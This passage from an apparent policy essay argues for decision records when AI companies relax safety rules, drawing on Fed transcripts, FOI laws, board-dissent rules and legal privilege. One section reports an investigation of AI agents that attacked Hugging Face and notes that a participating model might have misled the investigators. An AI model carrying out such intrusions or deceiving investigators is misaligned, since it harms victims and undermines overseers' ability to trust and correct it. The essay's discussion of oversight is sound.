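| Numbers cited | +44.6 | +77.8 |

Members gave longer speeches with more data and asked one another fewer questions. The averages are weak evidence on their own, because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and the economy was changing too. The comparison between newcomers and veterans is more convincing, since both groups attended the same meetings. When the researchers repeated the analysis using October 1990 as a false date for the change, they found almost no such differences.

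The newcomers also became somewhat less likely to disagree with Greenspan in the policy debate. But in the prepared discussion they used more data and covered a wider range of topics, and their colleagues, including Greenspan, took up their topics more than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity.

A more recent working paper, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), estimates a mathematical model of the committee on data from 1970 to 2008. It also finds that openness reduced dissent on average, but that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, mainly because members who wanted to look competent suppressed their own biases. Openness helped in recessions but hurt in booms. These results depend on the model's assumptions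 about what the right policy was.

Recording could chill discussion more at an AI company than at the Fed. An engineer can lose her job next week, whereas a Fed governor's full term is 14 years, and a company's careless wording can be used against it in a lawsuit, a risk the Fed's committee doesn't face. However, nobody is proposing to publish a transcript of Calder's meetings. The Fed results suggest collecting evidence and objections in writing before the meeting, because an audience seems to make people prepare better, and leaving the discussion itself unrecorded, because an audience seems to make people timid there.

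People might still settle everything before a meeting. Greenspan used to visit the other governors the week before to tell them which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because the effects were stronger among the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities. The problem could be larger at a company where everyone shares a building and a chat system.

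Freedom-of-information laws offer weaker evidence, since nobody can count the memos that officials decided not to write. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law, later regretted it, partly because he thought it made frank discussion harder. In *Does FOI Work?* (2010), Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London found few clear cases of central government officials leaving things off the record because of the law. They thought email and hurried decision-making had done more harm to record-keeping. Some officials told them that not having a record caused more trouble than releasing one. In 2012, a parliamentary committee heard confident testimony on both sides and could not conclude with certainty that the law had discouraged frank advice.

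### Making silence count as agreement

Corporate law gives dissenting directors a reason to put their objections on the record. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, a director who attends a meeting counts as having agreed to what the board does there. She can avoid this by having her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or by delivering a written objection by the end of the meeting or immediately afterward. Neither option is available if she voted for the action. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, applies a similar rule to unlawful dividends and share purchases but has no general rule of this kind for directors.

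A decision record could apply the same presumption to the people who approve a loosening. If Calder's chief risk officer has private doubts about 35 percent, a court will treat him as having agreed unless he writes them down, so he has a personal interest in making the file complete.

Extending the presumption to ordinary staff would be unfair. A junior engineer who says nothing while her boss's boss argues for a launch hasn't necessarily agreed to it. The form should let the people who ran the tests mark that they agree, disagree or were not consulted, and nothing should be inferred from a blank. The last option is useful because a later investigator would learn a good deal from a record showing that a company changed a hacking threshold without consulting its head of security testing.

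The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure that suits staff better. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can put her reasons in writing before managers sign it. The managers must answer in writing, and her objection stays with the file. She can also say whether she wants the objection made public.

When dissent is recorded, cautious people may object to everything to protect themselves. If every launch file contains ten boilerplate warnings, a reader can't tell which one mattered. Empty objections would be more tedious to write if each objector had to name the harm she expects and the result that would change her mind.

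### Who reads the record, and when

The company's directors should see the record before they approve a loosening, but an outsider also has to see it for anyone to check the directors' work. A law could make the company publish the record at once, publish it after a delay, or file it confidentially with a regulator or another outside body.

| | Immediate publication | Publication after two years | Confidential deposit |
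|---|---|---|---|
| In time to matter | Yes, for everyone | Often not, since newer models will have replaced the old one | Yes, if the outside body reads it and can act |
| Frankness | Probably lowest | Better, if the Fed is a guide | Probably best, though lawsuits remain a worry |
| Trade secrets | Lost once published, so companies will redact heavily | Many will have lost their value | Normally survive if the recipient must keep them confidential |
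| Discovery | Plaintiffs can quote the record in a complaint | Plaintiffs who sue earlier can request it | Plaintiffs can request the company's copy if they know it exists |

Immediate publication would help injured people most at the start of a lawsuit, when they need specific facts to survive a motion to dismiss. It would also produce the blandest documents. Some details, such as the tasks on which Calder's model performed best, would be dangerous to publish as well as commercially sensitive.

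The Fed's five-year delay would be too long for AI. California's time limit for injury suits could run out before the record appeared. Even two years is a long time in the life of a model. Delayed publication is mainly useful to historians, lawmakers and other companies, who could at least learn whether past reasons for loosening turned out to be good.

Confidential deposit is the only option that could get a frank and fairly complete record to a reader in time, but it depends on the recipient reading filings promptly. A state office with three employees and a growing backlog would do little more than store them. Even then, deposit would have some benefit, because the company could not rewrite the deposited copy.

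None of these arrangements would by itself keep the record from a plaintiff, since a court could still order the company to produce its own copy. The company should keep legal advice in a separate annex, because the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party who voluntarily gives privileged papers to the government generally loses the privilege against everyone else. Trade secrets need not keep an inside reader from seeing the record. Under OSHA's rule, a chemical plant must give the people who analyze its hazards the information they need, including trade secrets, but the plant can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

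The Fed combines several of these arrangements. It announces its decision the same day, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases the transcript after five years. An AI law could similarly require a company to deposit the full record before the change takes effect, publish the old and new text with the main reasons and the approvers' names on the day it takes effect, and release the rest after two years with dangerous details removed. A plaintiff who read the public notice would know there was a fuller record to request.

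### What outsiders could check at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack gives some idea of what an outside reader can do with internal records obtained without a lawsuit. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They questioned nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

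OpenAI was generous in some ways. For the investigators' first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back and gave them a much larger set, sooner than most plaintiffs get a second batch of documents. The investigators estimate that this set covered over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

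They still had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they were able to state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

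The agreed scope covered seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

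According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigators to have more access, so that they can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That would help explain why the agents misbehaved, but it would not necessarily show which managers had approved the test conditions or what warnings they had received. None of the seven questions covered either point. If each relaxed safeguard had had a decision record, three people with six days could have started from a list of names and dates.

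### Legal protection for candid records

If fear of lawsuits makes people guarded, a law could keep candid records out of court. Airlines have asked courts to protect the safety reports that pilots file voluntarily, with mixed results. A federal judge gave such reports a qualified privilege after the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to after the 2006 Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Congress has given hospitals more protection. Since 2005, the analyses they prepare for outside patient-safety organizations have been privileged, though patients' medical charts are not.

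The Supreme Court was skeptical of the argument that disclosure makes people less candid in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). A professor who had been denied tenure alleged discrimination, and the university wanted to withhold her colleagues' confidential assessments. The Court unanimously refused to create a privilege protecting them. It accepted that some reviewers might become less frank, but thought others would back up their criticism with specific examples. The newcomers at the Fed did something similar when they began citing more numbers.

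A broad, hospital-style privilege would hide too much at AI companies. It would cover the objections, rejected alternatives and unfavorable test results that the Raine family would need from OpenAI, and it would give companies a reason to put every awkward document in the protected file. The privilege is easier to defend for hospitals because an injured patient can still get her chart, which records what the doctors did. A user injured by a chatbot has her own conversation, but no comparable account of how the company decided to relax the safety rule.

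Narrower protections would be better. A law could forbid companies from punishing anyone for an objection in a decision record, even if the objection turned out to be wrong. That would go further than California's whistleblower rules, which don't cover ordinary disagreement. Judges could also tell jurors that disagreement is a normal part of a careful decision and doesn't prove negligence. Calder would then have less to fear from the security chief's objection, if someone had answered it properly.

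The law would also need a penalty for having no record, because the spoliation rules don't supply one. A company may even escape punishment in a private suit for destroying a required record, because the committee that drafted Rule 37(e) noted that a duty to keep information under another law doesn't necessarily create a duty to preserve it for the lawsuit. A statute could fix both problems by stating that an injured person may rely on the recordkeeping duty, and that a court may presume a missing entry would have hurt the company's case. If Calder left blank the entry for evidence against its new threshold, a jury could then assume that the company had such evidence and ignored it.
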